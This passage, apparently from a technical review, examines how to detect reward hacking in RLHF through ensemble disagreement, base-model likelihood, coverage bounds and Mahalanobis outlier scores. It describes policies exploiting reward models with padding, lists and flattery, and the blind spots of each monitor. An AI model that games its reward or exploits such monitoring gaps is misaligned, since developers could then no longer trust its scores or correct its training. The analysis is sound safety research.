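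The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. The worst-case and variance-penalised objectives showed no overoptimization, and the mean objective showed it only with noisy labels. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

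In PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised objectives reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy's final gold reward was considerably lower.

These experiments test disagreement as a penalty, not as a detector. A penalty succeeds if it steers training away from bad answers often enough to raise the final gold reward. A developer using disagreement to judge whether a particular run or answer exploits the reward model would need to know how often it misses exploitation and how often it raises a false alarm, but Coste and colleagues measured neither. Some of the benefit also comes from averaging alone, since the mean objective ignores disagreement and still avoided overoptimization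 under best-of-n with clean labels.

The closest they came to testing detection was plotting the ensemble's variance, a measure of disagreement among its reward models, during PPO. When the policy maximised the mean score, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. But it started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold suited to one ensemble would not suit the other.

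With noisy labels and the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. The penalty is meant to limit this rise, but it also makes disagreement a poorer check on the finished policy, because training has favoured answers on which the reward models agree, including any that they all overrate.

Banerjee and colleagues also use disagreement as a penalty, by making the KL penalty heavier for answers with higher variance. In a small simulation with three possible answers, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice. Taking the variance into account cut that chance to 0.15%. The simulation assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero, so the result doesn't apply to systematic errors shared by the whole ensemble.

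### Different pretraining and shared exploits

Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much the source of an ensemble's variety matters. They pretrained T5 language models with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with the source text.

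On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one of them picked the best of n answers, models with different pretraining scored its choice much lower than models with the same pretraining did, evidently because models with the same pretraining shared some of the same errors. The difference persisted in larger models. In both the Reddit and conversation tasks, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

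Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during RLHF on the Reddit task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The average correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. It was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

They then used ensembles of five reward models to choose answers and train policies, and judged the results with a larger T5 reward model. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, with the largest reward models and the mean objective, a pretrain ensemble's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. During RLHF, the T5 evaluator's scores sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models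 and least with pretrain ensembles, where it happened only when the members were the smallest models.

A second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model, detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 model, which probably shared some of the ensembles' errors because it had trained on the same preference data. The objectives generally differed little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. This is further evidence that averaging provides much of an ensemble's benefit.

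Some exploits survived even in the pretrain ensembles.

| Task | Change in the policy's outputs during RLHF |
|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | About 50% of answers contained lists, against about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters shared with the post |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers |

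Training made Reddit summaries longer but made summaries shorter when the reward was for factual consistency. Annotators had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training amplified that preference. Shorter summaries are safer for factual consistency because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. List answers became about as common with the ensemble as with three of its five members, so averaging can fail to remove an exploit even when some members reward it less than others.

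Eisenstein and colleagues classify these changes as reward hacks because the outputs had moved far from both the reference policy and the preference data. The lists and longer summaries were not necessarily all worse answers, but they show that an ensemble can push a policy towards a dominant mode that the preference data favoured only slightly or not at all.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose five reward models have learned that each extra sentence adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points, although extra sentences no longer help. Ten useless sentences will then raise the mean score by 10 points, but the standard deviation of the five scores will be only 0.7, because all five models reward padding by similar amounts. The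 researchers warn that other methods may have the same weakness, including those that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

The padding example follows from an exact relationship. For any answer, with all scores on a common scale,

average squared error of the members = disagreement + (error of their mean)²

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. In the earlier table, the answer that one member overrates has an average squared error of 4.05, of which 3.24 is disagreement. For the answer that all members overrate, the average squared error is 2.254, and disagreement makes up only 0.004 of it.

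Afrin and Shihab extend this relationship to whole distributions of answers. Suppose each of J reward models has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. If no model adds its own constant to a prompt's scores, then

error variance of the mean = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two always add up to σ². Averaging partly cancels the members' individual errors, and disagreement measures only the part that cancels. The error that the members share remains in full in the mean. The table shows the division for four reward models, in units of one model's error variance.

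| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the individual errors of the reward models in an ensemble stay the same size, the models' average score is more reliable when they disagree more. A developer who chooses the ensemble with less disagreement could therefore choose the worse one. Within a single training run, however, disagreement can also rise because the individual errors are growing, which can make the average less reliable. At a constant error correlation of 0.65, doubling each model's error variance doubles both the disagreement and the error variance of the average.

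The correlation between the reward models' errors can also change during training. Suppose the policy moves towards answers for which each model's error variance triples and the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.9. The error variance of the mean then rises from 0.74 to 2.78, but disagreement falls slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23, so a developer monitoring only disagreement would see a small improvement.

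Errors that reward models share matter more when a policy searches for high scores. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of the best of K answers is at most √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the error in the models' mean score, excluding any error that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally. With K = 32 and an error variance of 1 for each model, the limit is 2.6 points for a single reward model. Averaging four models with uncorrelated errors halves the limit to 1.3, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.65, it falls only to 2.3.

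Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models on school mathematics problems, using an exact check of the answer as the gold reward. For each of 120 test problems, the ensemble chose from 32 answers by a small language model. Averaging the five models' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. Adding a penalty for disagreement raised the share of correct choices only from 10.0% to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The language model's answers were correct only 3% of the time, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from the penalty.

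### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that a larger ensemble or a better statistic would reveal shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside information or further assumptions. Each model's score is the gold reward plus its error:

score = q + e

Choose any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Adding h to the gold reward and subtracting it from every model's error gives

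score = (q + h) + (e − h)

The scores are unchanged, so any statistic calculated from them is unchanged too. But the gold reward is different.

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose a policy gives a flattering reply and a blunt one equally often, every reward model scores the flattering reply 3 and the blunt one 1, and training makes the flattering reply dominant. This is benign entropy reduction if the gold rewards are also 3 and 1, but proxy exploitation if they are 1 and 3. The ensemble's scores, and therefore its disagreement, are the same in both cases.

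A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or an exact check, to tell the cases apart. A noisy evaluator can provide some of this evidence, but it is subject to the distortions described earlier for evaluators used in place of gold reward.

### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

Correlated errors also mean that an ensemble contains fewer independent opinions than members. For k members with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

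k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of votes from k judges is k when their errors are uncorrelated and 1 when their errors are identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

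The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The figure was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the task is closer to what reward models do because judges choose the better of two responses. In another test, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors.

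Using judges from different developers did not remove the correlation between them. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from two families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

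*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides broader evidence that models make similar errors. According to Kohli's summary, the paper studied more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

In Kohli's results, disagreement among the nine judges was a warning of error, but agreement could mislead. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when at least one dissented. The unanimous judges were still wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

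These figures come from fixed items not selected for high scores. An optimised policy may produce unanimous errors much more often, because its training rewards it for finding them. Some of Kohli's "errors" may also be defensible answers to ambiguous items, since the correct label is only a majority opinion. The judges disagreed more on items that divided the human annotators (rank correlation 0.30), so some of their disagreement reflects contested questions rather than mistakes.

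### How well disagreement predicts error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement identifies a reward model's mistakes, before ensembles became a common defence against overoptimization. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure error exactly. They then fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on comparisons between summaries, with labels sampled from the oracle's predictions.

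For each comparison, they measured the variance of the members' predictions and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the best result they obtained. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Because the oracle's predictions are taken as the truth, the test doesn't count any errors the oracle made.

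Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. These labels should have improved accuracy faster than randomly chosen ones if disagreement showed what the ensemble had yet to learn, but they did not, even after 4,096 comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results. However, Gleave and Irving tested only existing summaries. Answers from a policy trained to exploit a reward model may vary more in how unfamiliar they are, which could make disagreement more or less informative.

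Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, come closer to testing disagreement during an optimisation run. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, using different values of β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three smaller reward models, and took accuracy on school mathematics problems as the gold reward.

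| β in DPO | Average disagreement | Accumulated reward gap | Correlation between disagreement and the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | 31.1 | "moderate" |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | 43.0 | "higher" |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | 145.8 | "highest" |

Disagreement and the reward gap rose together across the three versions, and Sahoo and colleagues report a positive correlation between them within each run. This is weak evidence that disagreement detects exploitation, because they describe the correlations only in words and three values would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six.

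The gap itself is also hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues define it as proxy reward minus gold reward, after dividing each by its starting size. The gap was negative for most of the training, so normalised proxy reward was below normalised gold reward. They interpret the negative values as proxy overestimation, but under their definition overestimation would make the gap positive. In one run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting reward close to zero. The accumulated gap in the table includes only the moments when the gap was positive.

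The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. It argues that a higher β lowers the policy's entropy, but its proof concludes the opposite, and the measured entropies were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper looks for a link between disagreement and the reward gap, but it does not establish how strong the link is.

### Good answers that raise disagreement

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree wherever those comparisons leave the right score uncertain. This can happen with unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad. For example, if the policy learns a correct proof by a method absent from the preference data, there is no reason to expect the reward models to agree on its score.

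Reward models can disagree even when answers improve. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, reward models with different pretraining often disagreed about which answer was best, yet the selected answers usually beat the starting policy's. The ten scores for the correct Superman answer also varied widely, though some of that spread may come from arbitrary constants in the scores.

Benign narrowing can lower rank correlation even if the reward models' errors do not change. Suppose two reward models each score an answer as its quality plus an independent error with variance 1. If the variance of quality among the policy's answers is 4, the correlation between the models' scores is 4/5, or 0.8. Training may then remove the worst answers, leaving only good ones and reducing the variance of quality to 0.25. The correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, because the remaining answers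 are nearly equal in quality. The average variance between the two models' scores for the same answer does not change.

This is a possible alternative explanation for part of the fall in rank correlation during Eisenstein and colleagues' RLHF runs. Their experiment and Coste and colleagues' variance plot both lack a comparison run in which the policy moved equally far while only improving. One could make this comparison by training one policy with an exact checker and another with a member of the ensemble, then measuring disagreement on both at the same KL divergence. If disagreement rose equally in both, it would measure unfamiliarity and provide little evidence of exploitation.

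### Reading disagreement during training

Rising disagreement among reward models is a warning because models that score the same answer differently on a common scale cannot all be right. It does not show which model is wrong or whether the mean score is too high. A more direct sign of exploitation, which Bai and colleagues looked for, is that the scores of the reward model used in training diverge from those of the others.

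Evaluators should compare the ensemble's variance with its variance on the reference policy's answers to the same prompts, since label noise can make the variance high from the start. Reward models with different pretraining are more likely to disagree when one of them is wrong. An ensemble kept out of the policy's training is also a better check than one used in it, because the policy may have learned to avoid answers on which the training ensemble disagrees.

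Agreement among reward models, however many there are, does not rule out exploitation. Human review should therefore also include answers that score highly on every model, particularly if they share a format, length or stance that was much rarer under the reference policy.

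## How likely the favoured outputs were under the base model

Reward models trained on the same preferences can share an error, so a developer may want evidence that does not come from preference data. The base model provides some, because it was trained on ordinary text before any annotator compared two answers, and it assigns a probability to every possible response. If RLHF has only narrowed the output to good answers, the responses the trained model gives most often should be ones the base model already gave fairly often. They may instead be strange text that the base model would almost never produce if RLHF has exploited a flaw in the reward model.

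This reasoning works for gibberish but works badly for padding, flattery and needless lists. Base models write these readily, and RLHF with a KL penalty is more likely to produce them than gibberish.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Every extra token lowers the sum, so long responses nearly always have a lower log-likelihood than short ones. To compare responses of different lengths, researchers divide by the number of tokens, T, and often report the result as perplexity:

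perplexity = exp(−log p(y) / T)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one quarter. The lowest possible value is 1, for text that the model was certain to write.

Dividing by length creates a new problem, because predictable padding lowers perplexity. If a 50-token answer has a perplexity of 4, adding 50 tokens of stock phrases that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 each lowers the perplexity to 2.1. By this measure the padded answer looks more natural than the original, even though its total log-likelihood falls from −69.3 to −74.6 nats.

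The result also depends on which model does the scoring.

| Scoring model | What the policy's average log-likelihood reflects |
|---|---|
| Base model | How ordinary the responses are as text, before any fine-tuning |
| Reference policy | How readily the model gave such responses when reinforcement learning began |
| The policy itself | Its own entropy, with the sign reversed |

The last row only measures diversity. The first two rows can differ a good deal, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in a chat format that the base model may rarely use. A polite, well-organised reply can therefore be unlikely under the base model but common under the reference policy, even before reinforcement learning begins.

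Scoring outputs under the reference policy overlaps with what developers already track, because the negative of the average log-likelihood equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, as shown earlier. During narrowing, the KL divergence usually rises and the entropy falls, so their sum can rise or fall. In the earlier example of four equally likely responses, the sum stayed at 1.386 nats whether training favoured the best response or the worst.

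### The likelihood ratio repeats the proxy reward

Some developers may prefer to look at how much more likely a response has become, which is the ratio of its probability under the policy to that under the reference policy. At the exact solution of the RLHF objective,

log[π(y) / ρ(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

where π is the policy, ρ is the reference policy, r is the proxy reward, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and Z is a constant for the prompt. Ranking the responses to one prompt by this ratio therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by proxy reward. A response with a very high ratio is one that the reward model scores highly, which the developer knew already.

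Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the ratio can differ from the value the proxy reward implies. The mismatch shows where training has missed its target, but not whether the output deserved its reward. Only the absolute likelihood, log ρ(y) or its counterpart under the base model, adds information that the proxy reward does not contain.

### Why plausible exploits are cheaper

Absolute likelihood would be a good detector if exploits were usually improbable. The KL penalty works against this. Suppose one type of response starts with probability p under the reference policy, and everything else has the same, lower proxy reward. To give that type a probability of 0.9 after training, the reward model must score it higher by

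β · log[9(1 − p)/p]

| Starting probability | Advantage needed at β = 1 | Advantage needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (a padded answer) | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.4 | 1.14 |
| 1 in a billion (a nonsense string) | 22.9 | 2.29 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an advantage of 3.0 means predicting that people would choose the padded answer 95% of the time, while an advantage of 22.9 means predicting that they would choose the nonsense by odds of about nine billion to one. Reward models are much more prone to the first error. Kwa and colleagues searched an open reward model for overrated token sequences and found no error nearly as large as the second.

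The list-filled answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment are a real example of an exploit that needs only a small reward advantage to become common. If the reference policy used lists about as often as the preference data did, 8% of the time, an advantage of 2.4 at β = 1 would raise them to half of all answers. No likelihood check would flag a format that common.

A check for outputs that were improbable under the reference policy is even less likely to find any with best-of-n. Best-of-n selects from n responses sampled from that policy, so it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. With 1,000 draws, a one-in-a-billion string has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being the output. Yet gold reward still fell under best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though every response was sampled from the reference policy.

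With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), the nonsense string needs a reward advantage of only 2.3, and with no penalty any advantage is enough in principle. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the current policy also weakens the penalty. Each new stage multiplies the odds again, so after four stages with the same reward and β = 1, an advantage of 5.7 has the same effect as one of 22.9 in a single stage. The KL divergence from the latest reference policy may look modest throughout, which is a good reason to keep scoring outputs under the original base model as well.

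The table gives probabilities for types of response. Even a sensible 100-token answer may have a probability far below one in a billion, because there are so many ways to word it. A developer can estimate how common a type was by sampling many answers from the reference policy and counting those that belong to it. If none of 1,000 samples does, the type's probability is very likely below 0.3%. Length and wording do not distort this count as they do perplexity, but someone must first decide which answers belong to the type.

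### Perplexity during training

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared good and bad PPO runs to find measurements that would reflect quality without human or GPT-4 evaluation. The candidates included perplexity, KL divergence from the reference policy and average response length. In the run that collapsed, the model gave uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity.

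A developer who expected exploitation to raise perplexity would have judged this model healthy, because its perplexity fell. If perplexity was computed with the policy itself, the fall mainly shows that the policy had come to assign higher probability to its own outputs. If it was computed with a fixed model, predictable padding would produce such a fall. In either case, the fall doesn't distinguish a policy that has settled on good answers from one that has settled on bad ones, so recognising the collapse required other evidence.

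Greater length is also an unreliable sign of collapse. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that standard PPO, with a KL penalty, made outputs much longer in every setting tested. Because length changes so often, it is safer to compare the perplexities of responses of similar length, or of only the responses' opening passages.

### Reasoning models and their base models

The best-known use of base-model perplexity comes from training on verifiable rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity, under the base model, of solutions to competition mathematics problems, some written by the base model and some by a version trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more likely solutions. Yue and colleagues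 concluded that training had mostly made the model better at producing reasoning it was already capable of.

This is the pattern one would expect from benign entropy reduction. The reward came from checking answers, single-attempt accuracy improved, and the favoured solutions were already likely under the base model. But the result doesn't show that perplexity separates the two cases, which would also require finding higher perplexities in a run that exploited its reward. A policy that settled on a common misconception would have perplexities as low as the mathematics model's.

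*ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long reinforcement learning, reports that its trained model solved some tasks on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. If so, good training can also make very unlikely answers common, and a check for low likelihood would wrongly flag training's most valuable results. *ProRL* also periodically replaced its reference policy, so likelihood under the latest reference policy would not show how far the model had moved from its base.

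The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks and amounts of training. For detecting exploitation, they suggest only that benign training often, but not always, favours answers that were likely under the base model.

### When likelihood is what the reward model overrates

Annotators may prefer familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They compared answers that annotators had rated as equally correct and found that people tended to prefer the one that a base model considered more likely. They write the learned reward as

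r(y) = true quality + α · log ρ(y) + noise

where α measures the strength of the bias. Leaving out the noise and substituting the rest into the exact solution gives a policy proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

A positive α therefore sharpens the reference policy even among answers of equal quality. Suppose two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The exponent is then 6, and the more typical answer ends up at 92%, whereas it would have stayed at 60% with no bias.

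When a reward model overrates familiar text, the overrated answers are those already likely under the reference policy, so the usual reading of the check, that exploitation favours unlikely outputs, is backwards. A rise in likelihood under the reference policy fits this bias and benign narrowing equally well. Whether the extra reward is an error depends on what counts as gold reward. If people are better off with familiar wording because it is easier to read, some of the bias reflects a real preference. If they choose it without gaining anything, training has narrowed the policy for no benefit, though the outputs have not necessarily become worse.

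The extreme form of the bias is to reward a model for likelihood alone. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where they ask how a model could improve without outside feedback. They suggest that a model may be better at recognising a good response than at producing one in a single attempt. Training can then move probability towards the responses the model itself scores highly, which they call sharpening. In their main example, the score is the model's own log-likelihood.

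With that score as the reward, the exact solution is proportional to ρ(y)^(1 + 1/β). Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 50% of the time, a second 30% and a third 20%. With β = 0.5, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. If the first answer is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 78%. If the first is a misconception and the second is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 17%. Entropy and likelihood change by the same amounts in both cases.

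The theory therefore explains how narrowing can help when the model's most likely answers are also its best, but it does not establish that they are. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, majority voting helped on GSM8K and hurt on TruthfulQA, so a rise in likelihood may accompany better answers on some prompts and worse ones on others.

### Coverage and where a reward model can be trusted

Likelihood under the reference policy also indicates where a reward model's measured accuracy applies. Developers usually train and validate reward models on answers from the reference policy or a similar one. If reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers that were rare in that sample, the measured accuracy is weak evidence of how well the reward model scores them.

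The theory of coverage makes this precise. In the self-improvement paper, coverage concerns whether a model gives its own best-scoring response often enough to learn from it. If that response has a probability of one in 1,000, it takes 1,000 draws on average to see it once. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-n with an imperfect reward model. They measure how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the reference policy does:

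C = average of π(y)/ρ(y) over responses from π

Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers, as a root mean square. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then shows that the average error on the answers of any policy π is at most

ε · √C

For best-of-n, C cannot exceed n, so the limit is at most ε√n. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among the candidates, but they also loosen the limit on error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper's bound on the shortfall from the ideal policy adds the two effects:

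C/n + ε√n

Here C refers to the ideal policy. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 100, and well beyond that the second term grows faster than the first shrinks. The paper proposes a more cautious way of selecting answers that limits how far any answer's probability can rise. Its guarantee does not worsen as the number of draws grows.

Exploits that are common under the reference policy are hard to catch by likelihood but fairly easy to catch by validating the reward model against human ratings. Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except padded answers, which make up 30% of the reference policy's output and which it overrates by 3 points. Its root-mean-square error is then about 1.6 points, and anyone who compared its scores with careful human ratings of ordinary answers should notice. Rare exploits are easier to catch by likelihood, but validation can easily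 miss them. A nonsense string with a probability of one in a billion could be overrated by 23 points and add less than 0.001 to the root-mean-square error.

This is much less reassuring when the KL penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, the reward model has to overrate padding by only 0.3 points, which produces a root-mean-square error of 0.16. An error that small could easily go unnoticed among the reward model's other errors. Checking the model against the original annotators' choices would not expose it if those annotators liked padding.

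C measures how wrong a reward model could be, and a policy with a large C may still give excellent answers. Low coverage is a reason to collect new judgements on the affected answers.

### Distance in a reward model's own representation

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it doesn't distinguish an odd choice of word from an odd refusal. Several researchers have instead examined the internal vectors that a network computes for each response, hoping that these more directly reflect the response's meaning or the qualities people care about.

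*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward model with an information bottleneck. An encoder, made of a language model with an added layer, turns a prompt and response into a short vector with some random noise. A small network computes the score from that vector alone. Training favours accurate predictions of annotators' choices and penalises information in the vector, measured as the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. Shifting the mean of one coordinate from 0 to 2, for example, adds 2 nats. The encoder should therefore keep only the features that improve preference predictions enough to offset their penalty.

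The bottleneck removes information that does not help predict the labels, so it can keep features that people do not value if they do help. For example, if annotators reliably chose longer answers, length would help predict their choices and could pass through. In later experiments, however, the model led to substantially shorter answers than a standard reward model did, so it seems to have dropped at least part of the preference for length.

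Miao and colleagues noticed that many bad answers from RLHF-trained policies lay far from the starting policy's answers in this space. They based the Cluster Separation Index (CSI) on this observation and calculate it in three steps.

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest answer by the SFT model, which is the reference policy here.
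3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the CSI rises to 45 + 80 = 125. A policy that always gave a typical SFT answer would have a CSI near zero despite its lack of variety. The index therefore rises when the policy gives kinds of answers that the SFT model did not, rather than whenever variety falls.

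In a run with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and a standard reward model, the CSI rose abruptly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it remained much lower when the bottlenecked model supplied the reward. To check what the outliers were, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the trained policy's answers as overoptimized if they were too cautious, strayed from the user's request, or repeated themselves at length. Most of the answers labelled overoptimized lay far from the SFT model's. The paper's simulations with a gold reward model test whether the bottleneck prevents overoptimization, so the evidence that the outliers are overoptimized comes from GPT-4's labels.

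### From distance to a statistical test

A longer version of the work replaces the clusters with a standard measure of how unusual a point is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Mahalanobis distance from the SFT model's answers:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the vector for one answer, μ is the average vector for SFT answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula measures how far an answer is from the average, relative to how much SFT answers vary in that direction. If SFT answers have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 4 in the second.

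If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. With 128 coordinates, one of the sizes the researchers used, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of SFT answers. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's answers beyond such a cut-off. The researchers first discard the most extreme SFT answers so that the rest are closer to normal. This shrinks the estimated spread, so more than 1% of all SFT answers may lie beyond the cut-off.

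Tests of the distance covered four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had consistently larger distances than the policy's other answers, which stayed close to the SFT group. With a standard reward model, MOP was low early in training and later rose sharply. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the labelled answers nearly as well.

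MOP detects unfamiliar outputs in a space designed to reflect preferences; it does not measure diversity. If the policy collapses onto a single answer, MOP falls to zero when that answer is typical of the SFT model and rises to 100% when it lies beyond the cut-off. This is true whether the answer beyond the cut-off is very bad or better than anything the SFT model wrote.

The important question is how often unfamiliar answers are bad, and some of the evidence is encouraging. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with the bottlenecked reward model won many more than they lost against policies trained with a standard one, and their MOP stayed low. So, at least on these tasks, a policy can improve while its answers stay in the familiar region. Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop a run with a standard reward model. The resulting policy beat both the one trained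 to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This result is closer to a test of practical value than the labelled plots are, because it measures the quality of the policy a developer would have kept.

Several features of the tests still favour the method. GPT-4's instructions named three conspicuous faults: severe repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance. A fluent, relevant and flattering answer would have had none of them. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, since the researchers had no gold score in these experiments. They labelled only the trained policy's answers, so the tests do not show how many equally poor answers lay inside the SFT group, where a distance measure cannot detect them.

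They propose adding the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty. MOP then stays low throughout, but this provides no evidence for detection because the penalty rewards keeping it low. A developer who trains with this penalty needs a different measure to check the finished policy, just as one who penalises disagreement in an ensemble can no longer rely on that ensemble's agreement.

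Miao and colleagues justify the penalty with a proof that connects it to reward uncertainty. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features in s, and the true weights lie somewhere in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones. With the features centred on zero, the lowest reward consistent with that range is

estimated reward − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. The second term grows with the Mahalanobis distance, because comparisons between SFT answers say little about directions in which those answers hardly vary. Like coverage, then, the distance shows where the reward could be wrong. The proof treats preferred and rejected answers as draws from the same distribution. This can only be approximately true, since features that predict preference must differ between the two groups on average.

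The method also depends on the bottleneck. In the internal space of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to the answers that GPT-4 had labelled. A developer with an ordinary reward model would have to train a second one as a monitor, and it could learn the same mistaken preferences if it were trained on the same comparisons. According to the 2024 paper, monitoring also requires generating answers to test prompts and detects problems with some delay.

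### Similarity between the policy's hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the vectors it computes at each layer as it processes text. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared these vectors for pairs of responses. Pairs with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, and this gap grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer reward-model scores.

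These correlations show that the policy's hidden states carry information about preferences. They do not provide a detector of reward-model exploitation, because the same similarity tracks both the human labels and the proxy's scores. A developer needs a detector when the labels and scores disagree, and the correlations do not show which of the two the hidden states will follow in that case.

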